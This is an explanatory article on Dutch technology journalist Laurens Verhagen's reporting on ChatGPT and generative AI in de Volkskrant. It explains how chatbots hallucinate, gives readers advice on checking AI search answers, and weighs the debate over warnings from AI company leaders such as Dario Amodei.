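# Laurens Verhagen's reporting on ChatGPT and generative AI in de Volkskrant

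## Who Laurens Verhagen is and what he was writing about

Laurens Verhagen (born 23 January 1969) is a Dutch journalist who writes about technology for the daily newspaper *de Volkskrant*. He studied philosophy and ran news websites for years before becoming a newspaper writer. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, his subjects have included chatbots, the people who build them and books about the technology. A chatbot is a language model that users can converse with. It is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. Verhagen is a different person from Paul Verhagen, an analyst at the research institute HCSS, and Jens Verhagen, a journalist at other papers.

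*De Volkskrant* began as a Catholic trade-union paper and dropped its Catholic subtitle in 1965. It was outspokenly left-wing for a period before becoming a broad quality newspaper. The Belgian group DPG Media publishes it. Inct.nl's *Pieter Klok nieuwe hoofdredacteur de Volkskrant* (2019) uses the group's earlier name, De Persgroep.

### From philosophy to online news

Wijfjes and de Jong (2011) outline Verhagen's early career in *De hoofdredacteur*, a collection of interviews with Dutch editors-in-chief. He earned a degree in philosophy at the University of Amsterdam and joined *Filosofie Magazine* as an editor in 1998. A year later he moved to Webwereld, a computing news site, where he rose to editor-in-chief. In 2006 he took charge of NU.nl, the first Dutch site to publish news around the clock. By the time of the interview, NU.nl had thirteen editors, 5.5 million unique visitors a month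 and the largest audience of any news site in the country.

The interview shows an editor who liked new technology and tried a lot of it. Under Verhagen, NU.nl added sites for sport, business and readers' links, and it was among the first news organisations to use Twitter actively. Some ideas failed, including Hier.nl, where people could post reports about their own surroundings. Verhagen's blunt explanation was that people simply can't write.

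He was just as blunt about newspapers, which he said had treated the internet as a sideline for years. He opposed a government plan to subsidise their digital projects because he thought the money would not give them the drive to innovate and would put sites like his at a disadvantage. Salespeople regularly asked whether the newsroom could cover an advertiser's product. He refused, because he believed a newsroom that agrees to this stops taking its readers seriously.

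His view of errors is more interesting given what he later wrote about. He told the interviewer that speed and quality conflict, and that an online newsroom that knows a story is correct should publish before it has reached everyone for comment. He accepted that there would be mistakes, as long as the site was open about them. It named its sources so that readers could see where a report came from, and editors who made mistakes wrote back to the readers who spotted them. This tolerance of errors depends on readers being able to trace a statement to its source.

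Verhagen left NU.nl in November 2011. The following February, *Laurens Verhagen naar de Persgroep Digital* (Huijzer, 2012) reported his move to the online arm of De Persgroep. *Persgroep bundelt online in Persgroep Digital* (Huijzer, 2011) lists the group's Dutch newspapers at the time as *AD*, *de Volkskrant*, *Trouw* and *Het Parool*. A colleague, Mick van Loon, got the popular sites, and the company's director spoke of leading in both the popular and the quality segment, which suggests that Verhagen got the quality titles. He was certainly working on one of them by July 2013, when *Volkskrant wordt 100% deelbaar* (inct.nl, 2013) called him online editor-in-chief and reported his announcement that the new *Volkskrant* site would make sharing articles central.

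It is less certain when he moved from managing the site to writing for the paper. Journa's *Laurens Verhagen*, an online index of his articles, covers 2014 onwards and highlights a *Volkskrant* piece from 1 July 2017, so he was writing for the paper by mid-2017 and probably from about 2014. Journa gives no job title. "Technology journalist" describes his work but may not be his official title.

### An article on repairing the internet

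Three months before ChatGPT appeared, Verhagen published a piece that shows where he stood on the technology industry. *Het internet, maar sterk verbeterd* ("The internet, but much improved") ran in *de Volkskrant* on 20 August 2022, on two pages of the books and science section. It is a double interview about the books *Stuck on the Platform*, by Geert Lovink, who holds a research post in media studies at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, and *Alive and Clicking*, by Rudy van Belkom, director of a Dutch foundation that studies the future of technology.

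Both tell the familiar history in which Tim Berners-Lee designed a web that gave everyone access to all information. In the "Web 2.0" that followed, large companies gave people a place to publish and took their data in return. By 2022 optimists were promising that "web3" would fix this by using the blockchain, a shared digital ledger with no central keeper, to cut out the large companies. Berners-Lee himself was working on personal data vaults. Neither interviewee believed in a miracle cure, and Verhagen arranged their suggestions under three headings.

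He began with citizens and politicians. People find it hard to stop using data-hungry apps because the apps are convenient and addictive, and all their friends use them. Lovink had given up on changing the internet through individual behaviour, saying that such attempts had failed. Van Belkom put more faith in education, but thought people need to understand human nature as much as media, because disinformation spreads partly through our appetite for news that confirms our prejudices. He was harsher on politicians. The lower house passed a law giving public bodies and private parties wide powers to share citizens' data on the same day that a report appeared on the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly treated parents as fraudsters.

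The second half of the article in de Volkskrant (2022) is about regulation. Van Belkom welcomes a requirement in the European Union's Digital Markets Act that messaging services work with one another. If a WhatsApp user could write to someone on Signal, a smaller rival, switching would be easier, so the requirement might lead to competition and, with it, innovation. Lovink objects that the new laws respond to developments that began in 2003, while the danger now comes mostly from China, which makes many of the drones and smart cameras used in the Netherlands.

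The third suggestion was to stop technology companies from laying out public space. Van Belkom compared that space to a shopping street, where Facebook may have a shop but should not own the whole street. Lovink wanted to go further and build the internet as public infrastructure, from the undersea cables up to the apps. He was silent for a long time when he was asked at the end whether he was hopeful, and then said he preferred to speak of urgency.

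Most of the harsh criticism in the piece comes from the two authors, but some is Verhagen's own. He writes that the technology companies have grown more powerful and richer, and he blames this for problems including disinformation, "perverse" business models and addictive apps. He describes social media as private property that people mistake for public space, with owners who act as gatekeepers and are far from neutral. He is also dry about the optimists, calling *Wired*, an American technology magazine, their house journal and quoting its cover line promising an internet "100% Less Evil". He gives no technology company a chance to respond.

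So he was a critic of the large companies' power before generative AI became front-page news, though an interview with two critics about their own books will lean towards their views. A year earlier, in *NPO wil onafhankelijk van big tech blijven* (2021), he had covered the Dutch public broadcaster's wish to stay independent of the same companies, but that wish is the broadcaster's and is not evidence of his own opinion.

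### How a language model writes

Dutch readers could find an explanation of ChatGPT within a day of its release that November. On Neerlandistiek, a website about Dutch language and literature, *een reis naar de eenhoorns met ai* (2022) described a system trained on hundreds of billions of words, presumably mostly scraped from the internet, that had learned which words tend to appear near each other.

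The fuller account by Verberne (2024), in *Is de zoekmachine van de toekomst een chatbot?*, her inaugural lecture as a professor at Leiden University, starts from a single unfinished sentence:

*De trein kon niet verder want er lag een boom op het …*

("The train could go no further because a tree was lying on the …") Anyone who speaks Dutch will supply *spoor*, "track". A language model gets there by calculation. It assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the words so far. *Spoor* would score high and *dak* ("roof") lower. *Weg* ("road") makes sense but would score very low, because it takes the article *de* and the sentence has *het*. The program chooses a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position, until it has a paragraph or a page. In symbols, the probability of a whole text of *n* words is

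P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". Real systems mostly work with pieces of words, and they usually draw at random among the likely candidates, which is why the same question can yield two different answers.

The probabilities come from training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in existing texts, and after its predictions a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. This also teaches the model something of what words mean. Verberne illustrates this with a word her audience would not know: *I was prescribed gleevec, but it gives me dry skin.* The listener concludes that gleevec is a medicine from the surrounding words alone. Linguists have worked with this idea since 1954, but the transformer, a type of model from 2017, made it so productive. It calculates relations between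 all the words in a text, even distant ones, so it can connect the train at the start of the sentence with the track at the end.

At this stage the model can only continue a text. Given a question, it might continue with another question. To make a chatbot, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on example conversations, so that the most likely continuation of a question is an answer. Fine-tuning can have side effects. Verberne's group trained a GPT model on empathetic dialogues, and it became friendlier but could no longer answer whether the moon or the sun is bigger.

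Next-word prediction does not check sentences against the facts, so a model can also produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. One partial remedy is to have a search engine retrieve relevant documents, from which the model then formulates an answer. This also gives the model access to news from after its training. AI answers in search, which Google shows above or in place of its list of links, work broadly this way. Since Verberne's lecture, developers have added a lot of further training, much of it rewarding models for solving problems correctly, but models still generate text piece by piece.

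### From ChatGPT to the chatbots of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, surprising specialists as well as the public. VU Amsterdam's *The Open AI party is over, for now* (2025) reports that only the day before, Frank van Harmelen, an AI researcher at the university, had said natural conversation with a machine on any subject could be ten years away.

In February 2023 Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot, and Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Coming to Search Engines. Can You Trust Them?*, which also covered the Chinese company Baidu, described how users would get a direct answer or a conversation instead of the usual list of links. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in 2024, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, became the third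 major competitor with Claude.

By December 2025 Van Harmelen saw no overall winner among chatbots, though he considered Claude best at code and Gemini best at images. He said so in a *Volkskrant* article for ChatGPT's third anniversary, but VU Amsterdam does not name the article's author, so there are no grounds for crediting it to Verhagen. A year later the strongest models open to the public were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The chatbots that readers learned about in early 2023 were much weaker than those available in late 2026, so any advice from that time should be presented with its date.

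### The size of the work and how much of it is open

AI is one of many subjects Verhagen covers. Journa lists 1,118 of his articles, about a hundred a year, with the newest from December 2024. Most of the recent ones are for *de Volkskrant*. Others appeared in the Belgian titles *De Morgen*, *HLN* and *Humo*, and in a few Dutch outlets, including NU.nl.

Three *Volkskrant* articles with his byline deal directly with AI. *Yuval Noah Harari orakelt in ‘Nexus’ over AI* (October 2024) reviews the historian's book on information networks and says he regularly overreaches. *Google geeft nu antwoorden met een chatbot* (27 June 2025) gives four tips for dealing sensibly with Google's new answers. *Anthropic-oprichter Dario Amodei bouwt aan AI en waarschuwt er tegelijk ook voor* (24 February 2026) profiles Anthropic's co-founder.

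Journa gives only the headline, date and newspaper for each of these articles. The full interview with Lovink and Van Belkom is available online because Lovink's employer posted both pages, but it predates ChatGPT. A headline can show an article's subject and sometimes, as with Harari, its verdict. But it is poor evidence of the article's reasoning, especially because at many newspapers editors rather than reporters write the headlines.

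## What he told readers about using and trusting chatbots

Verhagen's article offering readers direct advice on chatbots appeared on 27 June 2025, under a headline that translates as "Google now gives answers with a chatbot: four tips for dealing with that sensibly". *De Volkskrant* put it in the *Beter leven* ("Better living") section of its website rather than under *Tech*, where his profile of Dario Amodei appeared eight months later. The paper apparently meant the piece for anyone who uses Google, including people who had never opened ChatGPT and now found a language model's text above their search results.

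There is no known hands-on test of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bing or Bard under Verhagen's byline, though Journa's long index may well contain one. Many others were giving advice on Google's answers by June 2025, and some of his four tips may have matched theirs, but the headline alone does not show which.

Verhagen's old rule at NU.nl was that mistakes are tolerable if a site names its sources and its editors answer to readers. A Google answer with links beside it meets about half of that standard, because readers can trace the statement but no editor answers to them for it.

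### When the chatbot moved into the search page

Prakash (2023), in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*, reported a warning from Google itself in the summer of 2023. Debbie Weinstein, the head of its British business, did not consider Bard a place to go for accurate information. Readers could easily act on that at the time, because Bard and the search engine were separate websites and anyone who doubted the chatbot could look the matter up.

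AI answers in search make this harder, because the text that needs checking now sits at the top of the page where people used to check things. *Your Guide to the New Google*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people, urges its members to be sceptical of the summaries. It opens with people who searched for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, and got a top result that was not the police's own. Telephone numbers are a good example of the danger, because people look them up without a second thought and can't tell by sight whether one is wrong.

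### Why false statements come out fluently

Digital Watch's *When language models fabricate truth* points out that the most likely next word is not necessarily the correct one. In one of its examples, from the Netherlands, a chatbot misrepresented parties' political programmes and falsely attributed positions on Ukraine to them.

According to Western University's *Using Web Search and Memory Functions to Make Your Chatbot Experience Safer*, a guide for teachers, chatbots tend to give a vague overview of a topic and then invent specifics, such as books and articles that do not exist.

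An invented example shows why. Suppose someone asks what year a small provincial museum opened. The training texts contain thousands of sentences about museums opening, so the model has learned very well how to word one. But the year this museum opened may appear in those texts only once, or never. The model then assigns low probabilities to many years, perhaps 4% to 1987 and 3% to 1991. If the program picks 1987, the reader sees "The museum opened its doors in 1987" without the percentages, and the sentence would be exactly the same if the model had given that year 99%.

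A chatbot can also continue a text with "I don't know", and developers can make that answer more or less likely through training. The effect depends largely on how they score answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and admitting ignorance is better.

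A chatbot's confident tone makes its errors harder to notice. Wiggers (2025), in *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* ("Beautiful unreliable technology"), a lecture at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, describes ChatGPT as conversing confidently and writing fluent sentences, and calls language models a potential source of disinformation because they make errors. People often hesitate or get vague when they are making something up, but a chatbot's prose stays just as smooth, so readers lose a warning sign they are used to relying on.

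### What web search solves and what it leaves

With web search, the chatbot must first turn the user's question into a query, as Western University explains, before it can open documents and answer from them. This is a great improvement for a question about the museum's opening year. If the results include the museum's own history page, the model can read the year there instead of producing one from the general pattern of such sentences.

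But each step can go wrong. The query may miss the point of the question, or the search engine may return a page about another museum with a similar name. The model may also misread a good page or add a detail that is not on it. Western University describes the method as connecting the chatbot to a verified body of knowledge, but the open web is not verified.

An incident in March 2023 involved several of these failures at once. Someone on the discussion site Hacker News joked that Google had shut Bard down. When a user asked Bard about this, it answered that it had closed, and cited the joke. The user posted the exchange on Twitter, and a news article discussed the tweet. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then told people that Bard had shut down, and cited the article. Willison (2023), a programmer who recorded the chain on his blog, adds that someone else had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage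 of the closure. Because Bing cited a real article, anyone who saw the link but didn't open it had good reason to believe the answer.

Google's AI answers contained similar mistakes. An article in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, distinguishes answers in which the system repeated a joke as fact from answers it made up because it had too little information, such as the claim that dogs have played professional basketball and hockey. The article also reports that Google's AI repeated the old lie that Barack Obama is a Muslim, an answer Google later removed. People call almost any AI mistake a hallucination, but the word hides where this one came from, because the lie had circulated for years before today's chatbots existed.

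In the strict sense, a hallucination is a false statement that the model generated without a source. This differs from an outdated answer, which was once true, and from an accurate summary of a source that is wrong. All three look the same to a reader, but a check that exposes one can miss another.

### Trying the usual advice on one question

An imaginary peat museum in the fictional Dutch town of Veenhaven has been closed on Mondays since January 2025. In June of that year, someone asks Google whether it is open on Mondays, and the AI answer is, "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m." This false answer is plausible and precise, and it could have arisen in at least four ways.

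| What went wrong | What the reader finds behind the link | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the model filled in the hours that museums usually keep | The museum's home page, which gives no hours | Opening the link |
| Misreading: the model dropped a condition | "Open on Mondays in the school holidays" | Reading the whole sentence |
| Outdated answer: the model used a page from 2023 | The same hours as in the answer | Looking for a date, or for a newer notice |
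| Bad source: a site that rents out cottages got the day wrong | The same hours as in the answer | Going to the museum's own website |

The following advice comes not from Verhagen but from *How to get the most from AI*, a guide for the general public by the Australian fact-checking service AAP FactCheck. The guide recommends giving clear and specific instructions, asking for sources and always reviewing the result. It also recommends that a qualified human have the final say on important decisions, especially those about money, health, law or safety.

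Asking a more specific question helps somewhat. "Is the museum open on Monday 14 July 2025?" may steer the search towards recent pages and bring up the rule about school holidays, but it doesn't solve the problem with the cottage site. If the model makes up the hours anyway, the false answer may include the date, which makes it look more trustworthy.

Asking for sources is better advice, as long as people open them. Without web search, a chatbot can invent a reference as easily as an opening time, so the source may not exist. With web search, the link usually leads to a real page, but in half of the cases in the table that page supports the false answer. A reader who stops there will be more convinced of it than before.

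Checking the museum's own current notice or ringing the museum deals with all four, but by then the reader has done the search that the AI answer was supposed to save. Observant's *Made-up stuff* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper of Maastricht University, shows how long this can take. Its writer had asked Google why Bishop Gijsen, a Dutch Catholic bishop, stepped down, and the AI answer offered phrases such as "ongoing conflict" and "affairs". The writer found this vague and followed the links to the newspapers *AD*, *Trouw* and *NRC* and to Wikipedia, and half an hour later had a much more complicated story. Few people will spend half an hour on every search, and even professionals skip the checking. The same editorial recalls the journalist Peter Vandermeersch, who admitted after a case of made-up quotes that he had underestimated hallucinations.

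Reviewing an answer also takes some knowledge of the subject. AAP FactCheck quotes a Professor Lodge, who argues that critical thinking is closely linked to what a person already knows. Someone familiar with Veenhaven might remember finding the door locked on a Monday, but the person asking is a tourist, who has nothing to compare the answer with.

So the advice works best when people match the amount of checking to the stakes. A wrong museum opening time means a wasted bus trip, and a look at the museum's website is enough to prevent that. For a dose of medicine, the AI answer is at most a way to find the leaflet or work out what to ask the pharmacist. AARP's *Can I Trust Google's AI Search Results?* adds possible bias and the choice of sources as reasons to look past the summary. Every statement in a summary can be correct while all its sources take one side of an argument, and checking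 the facts one by one won't reveal that.

### How often chatbots get things wrong

In October 2025, around the time of Verhagen's article, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which measured how well chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including the Dutch NOS, put questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. They judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

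They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing reference or one that did not support the statement, appeared in 31%, and major factual errors in 20%. An answer could have both. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. In one outdated answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death.

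These results support the advice to open the links and show that the presence of a link alone means rather little. They do not give an error rate for the search answers Verhagen was writing about. The broadcasters tested Gemini as a chatbot, not the AI answers on Google's search page. They also chose news, where facts change quickly and an old page can mislead. The developers have since replaced the models with much stronger ones.

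A model's error rate also depends on how readily it guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm looks at the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

A rate of, say, 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. If a model with that rate gets 60 of 100 questions right, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines to guess on 16. Of the 84 answers it gives, about 29% are false. A model with the same 60 correct answers and a rate of 4% would give about 2 wrong answers and decline 38 times, so only about 3% of its answers would be false.

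The number of questions a model answers correctly also matters. If it gets 90 out of 100 right, a rate of 59% applies only to the other 10 and produces about 6 errors. A reader would need both numbers to judge how far to trust the model, and would also want to know whether the questions were similar to their own.

None of this measures Google's search answers either. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can answer from memory, while an AI answer in search starts from web pages. A model that rarely guesses could still tell the tourist that the museum in Veenhaven is open on Mondays if it is summarising the cottage site.

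## Whether his coverage moved from novelty to concern

The June 2025 article gave readers four tips for dealing with Google's chatbot answers. Eight months later, Verhagen wrote about a man who builds AI and warns the world about it. The difference between the two articles could reflect growing concern, but it could also have many other explanations.

### What a change of frame would look like

A news story's frame is the choice of what to present as the problem, what caused it, who may judge it and what people should do about it. Suppose a school discovers that half a class handed in essays written by ChatGPT. Two reporters could frame this differently and both be accurate in every detail. One might write about cheating, blame the pupils, quote the head teacher and end with software that detects AI text. The other might write about homework that a machine can do, blame the assignment, quote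 an education researcher and end with oral exams.

Early stories about a new technology often have a novelty frame. They describe what the technology can do, quote people who made or tried it, and invite readers to try it too. Stories with a concern frame describe harm, quote critics, victims or regulators, and recommend caution or rules. If Verhagen moved from novelty to concern, the problems he describes, the people he quotes and the actions he recommends should change over time. One gloomy article would not show such a shift, because a technology reporter writes about whatever happened that week.

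Before ChatGPT existed, the WRR, the council that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy, thought that inflated expectations and exaggerated fears distorted the Dutch discussion of AI, and called for more realism. Ontwerpen aan de journalistiek's *Bepaalt journalistieke aandacht voor AI het denken in Nederland?*, an article from a research group at a Dutch journalism school, cites the council. The article's introduction seems to say that the council blamed journalists' growing output for the distortion, but the phrases it quotes from the council are about the discussion as a whole.

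The same article summarises research which found that journalists tend to frame new technologies in very optimistic or very negative terms, and often describe benefits for society but risks for individuals. The group objects that this distracts from shared responsibility. An article of tips fits the pattern almost by definition, since both the danger and the remedy lie with the person searching. Other studies found that American and British news presents AI as the solution to a wide range of social problems and gives AI companies plenty of room to promote their products. When the group wrote, around ChatGPT's first anniversary, nobody had yet studied which stories about AI Dutch journalists support or criticise.

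### Seven dated articles

The comparison should also include two articles with Verhagen's byline about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *OpenAI wordt anders dan wat topman Sam Altman nodig achtte toch geen commercieel bedrijf*, published in the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen*, Verhagen (2025) reported that OpenAI would not become a commercial company after all, although Altman had thought it necessary. In *Schietincidenten en molotovcocktails bij huis Sam Altman illustreren anti-AI-sentiment*, Verhagen (2026) linked shootings and petrol bombs at Altman's house to wider hostility to AI.

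For the 2022 interview the table draws on the whole article, and for the others on the headline.

| Date | Paper and section | Problem | Who is named | Action proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2021 | *de Volkskrant*, media | Dependence on big technology companies | The public broadcaster NPO | Staying independent |
| 20 August 2022 | *de Volkskrant*, books and science | The companies' power over the internet | Lovink and Van Belkom | Regulation, public infrastructure |
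| 4 October 2024 | *de Volkskrant*, books | A famous author overreaching about AI | Yuval Noah Harari | None |
| 6 May 2025 | *De Morgen*, technology and science | Whether OpenAI becomes a commercial company | Sam Altman | None |
| 27 June 2025 | *de Volkskrant*, advice | Chatbot answers in Google | Google | Four tips |
| 24 February 2026 | *de Volkskrant*, technology | Dangers of AI, according to one of its builders | Dario Amodei | None |
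| 15 April 2026 | *de Volkskrant*, technology | Attacks on an AI executive's house | Sam Altman | None |

The last three rows get darker, from tips to warnings to petrol bombs. But the worry in the April article is different from Amodei's, because the danger comes from people who hate AI and the person in danger runs an AI company. Calling both worries "concern" hides this difference.

The table also contains no articles from the 26 months between August 2022 and October 2024, when ChatGPT was new and most newspapers were trying it out. Verhagen may have written about it enthusiastically, or sceptically from the first week. Without those articles, there is no early coverage to compare with his later work, so the table can't show whether he moved from novelty to concern.

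The table includes few articles even from the later years. If Verhagen kept writing about a hundred articles a year, he wrote about 340 between ChatGPT's release and mid-April 2026, and the five in the table are less than 2% of them. If the two from 2026 are counted as the worried ones, a random ordering of the five would put both last one time in ten, since there are ten ways to place two articles among five positions.

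This comparison leaves out three other *Volkskrant* pieces that would make the trend look stronger, because none can be credited to him. The first is the article for ChatGPT's third anniversary. The second is *Kan AI op eigen houtje de wereld terroriseren?* (2026), about whether AI could terrorise the world by itself, which the paper filed under its daily columns. The third is the paper's reporting on Prime Minister Rob Jetten's use of AI to write his posts. Joop's *Volkskrant betrapt Jetten op liegen over zijn AI-verslaving* recounts that reporting without naming a reporter.

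### Schools, jobs and newsrooms

None of the seven articles is about AI in education or at work. The closest to the media is the 2021 article about the public broadcaster, which predates ChatGPT. On these subjects, the articles contain no cases, no quotes from teachers or employees, and no stated harms or benefits. He has quite possibly covered all of these subjects in other articles.

The subject became hard to avoid at his own newspaper. Nieuws.nl's *Onderzoek* (2026) reports that AI Report, a news platform run by the technology journalist Alexander Klöpping, checked 252 opinion pieces from the preceding month in *NRC*, *Trouw*, *de Volkskrant*, *Het Parool* and *FD*. It found that AI had written 49 completely and another 57 in part, or 42% in total. Telling AI text from human text is error-prone, but even a method that wrongly flagged one human text in a hundred would misidentify only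 two or three in a set of this size.

The total combines opinion pieces from five papers, so it gives no separate figure for *de Volkskrant* and is not evidence about Verhagen's reporting. It is relevant, though, to his old rule at NU.nl that readers should be able to see where a report came from. Readers assume that the person named above an opinion piece did the thinking, and they cannot rely on that if a chatbot wrote the text.

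### The article on Dario Amodei

Verhagen's article of 24 February 2026 has a headline that translates as "Anthropic founder Dario Amodei is building AI and at the same time warning about it". It uses "and" where a more hostile headline might have used "but", and readers can take it as a charge of hypocrisy or as a description of a man in a difficult position. The headline of the Harari review was much harsher on its subject. The Amodei headline doesn't show how the article handles the tension or whom it quotes besides Amodei.

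Amodei had been warning about AI for years. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Graphic News' *Deskundigen op het gebied van kunstmatige intelligentie waarschuwen* (2023) counts about 350 signatories, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In 2025 Amodei turned to more immediate dangers. According to Big Technology, an industry newsletter, he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs.

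Amodei gave his fullest warning four weeks before Verhagen's article, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his prediction of "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubted whether its institutions were ready. He warned that civilisation as a whole would be damaged if people failed to intervene quickly and sensibly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

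Whether powerful AI is "inevitable" matters in understanding why Amodei runs an AI company despite his fears. If it will arrive whatever Anthropic does, staying out changes only who builds it, so a worried person has a reason to help build it. If it is not inevitable, every extra competitor makes the race faster, and Anthropic is helping to cause what Amodei fears. The company's early answer was that competition could improve safety. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he hoped for a "safety race".

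Amodei's urgency also comes from his forecast. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years and gives this as his reason for speaking out. But the same forecast is good news for Anthropic's investors, since a company close to building such a system is worth a lot of money. Readers can't tell from his words alone whether he is warning the public or promoting his company, and he may well be doing both.

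The policies he has argued for are somewhat better evidence. In the American press in 2025, he attacked a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation, which someone raising alarms to keep regulators away would be unlikely to do. He also wanted to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, though that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

### The dispute over warnings from AI companies

The Dutch magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* published the case against such warnings in November 2023. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, van Heezik (2023) interviewed Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe regards the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a convenient frame for technology companies because it moves attention from present problems to possible future ones and so helps them avoid regulation.

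The article's best example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. In an October 2023 speech, he quoted the extinction statement with approval but promised not to rush into regulation. He wanted a new institute to study the dangers first. Meanwhile, OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep ChatGPT out of the "high risk" category of its AI law, where the strictest rules apply, and according to *Time* it succeeded.

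Van Heezik also examines the financial ties between Anthropic and organisations that warn about extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, owned part of Anthropic and funded several of these organisations. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, was another early backer of the company, and his foundation had set aside almost half a billion dollars to recruit people to the cause. If Anthropic can beat OpenAI on safety, the attention these organisations generate may also help its business. Van Heezik sees this as rivals competing with one another and does not call it a conspiracy.

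Other critics go further and doubt the danger itself. The DAIR institute, a group of AI researchers, considers predictions of doom and utopia two versions of the same exaggeration, since both make the product sound immensely powerful. A newspaper that prints an executive's warning without checking it also repeats his claim about how good the product is. Vreekamp (2026), in *Vraag het Vreekamp*, a column on AI and journalism, similarly complains that people accept without hesitation AI companies' descriptions of their own models as powerful and "frontier".

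The strongest support for the other side comes from Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who has no chatbot to sell. He shared computer science's most prestigious prize for work that made today's AI possible. Deckmyn (2023) interviewed him for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* in *‘Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen’*. Bengio said that a year earlier he would have put superintelligence 20 to 100 years away, but he now estimated 5 to 20. He had expected language models to fail on questions unlike those in their training data, and mostly they did not. He regretted having ignored dangers that others had pointed out for ten or twenty years.

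He feared that the European AI law would be too slow and asked for an authority that could update its rules quickly. He said he did not know Altman well enough to judge whether he was sincere. Altman seemed sincere to him, but it did not sound very consistent to call for regulation and then say that nobody could comply with the European rules.

Bengio also accepted part of the builders' argument, that if he or a few countries slowed down, others would carry on. He compared the problem with nuclear weapons. Still, he had signed the March 2023 open letter in favour of a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. He had known the pause would never happen, but thought the letter worthwhile because it started a discussion.

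The companies did not invent the fear of extinction, but Dobbe could still be right that it pushes present harms out of the news. An honest warning can have that effect, and how often it does depends on newspapers as much as on executives. One Dutch episode counts against his claim. Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group Pause AI, drafted a petition in 2023 that gave extinction a prominent place, then shifted the emphasis to prejudice, disinformation and privacy because he expected fewer people to sign the first version. Two Dutch digital rights organisations, Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, still refused to sign.

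The argument continued in September 2026, when NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?* debated whether people should distrust everything AI bosses say. Paul Verhagen, the HCSS analyst, said there that the fundamental problem was the lack of democratic control over technology. That objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it concerns who gets to judge the danger.

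### Other explanations for a darker tone

If Verhagen's coverage did become more worried, the rapid improvement of the technology may be the reason. ChatGPT surprised the Amsterdam researcher Frank van Harmelen, who told VU Amsterdam that he had given up forecasting the day it appeared and that language models had since improved at unprecedented speed. In a 2026 interview with Trouw, Bas van der Veldt of the Dutch software company Afas called the arrival of a much better version of Claude a sledgehammer blow. Borrowing from Hemingway, he said the change had come gradually and then very suddenly. Claude now produced high-quality code faster than people did, he said, and programmers' work at Afas had changed drastically.

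If a technology gives more cause for alarm over time, a reporter whose attitude never changed would still write more alarming articles about it. The news agenda has a similar effect. Amodei's essay made headlines in January, and Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026), published the same day as Verhagen's article, covered Amodei's unease about the concentration of power in AI companies, so any technology reporter might have chosen to write about him that month.

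The sections of the newspaper explain at least as much. An advice article has to offer something readers can do themselves, so it will treat AI as a manageable nuisance even if its author is worried. A technology section can cover an executive's fears. A fair comparison would be between articles of the same kind, but the table has only one advice article. The nearest match for the two technology articles of 2026 is the one in *De Morgen* from May 2025. Across these three, the subject moved from OpenAI's legal form to Amodei's warnings within ten months, but three articles in two newspapers are weak evidence of a trend.

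Verhagen's interest in the power of the big companies began earlier. The 2021 headline was about independence from them, and he criticised their power in his own words in the interview with Lovink and Van Belkom. His May 2025 article on OpenAI's commercial ambitions fits that older interest. An article on Amodei would also fit if it dwelt on the power of AI companies. The headline on the Harari review suggests that he did not treat every large claim about AI as a reason for alarm. Harari was among the intellectuals who warned about AI in 2023, arguing that AI systems can make new AI systems, whereas nuclear bombs cannot build new bombs.

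The clearest change in Verhagen's record came before ChatGPT's release. At NU.nl he had been quick to put Twitter to use, and by August 2022 he was criticising the owners of social media. Even this may be less of a change than it looks, because an editor can adopt a tool without endorsing the company behind it.
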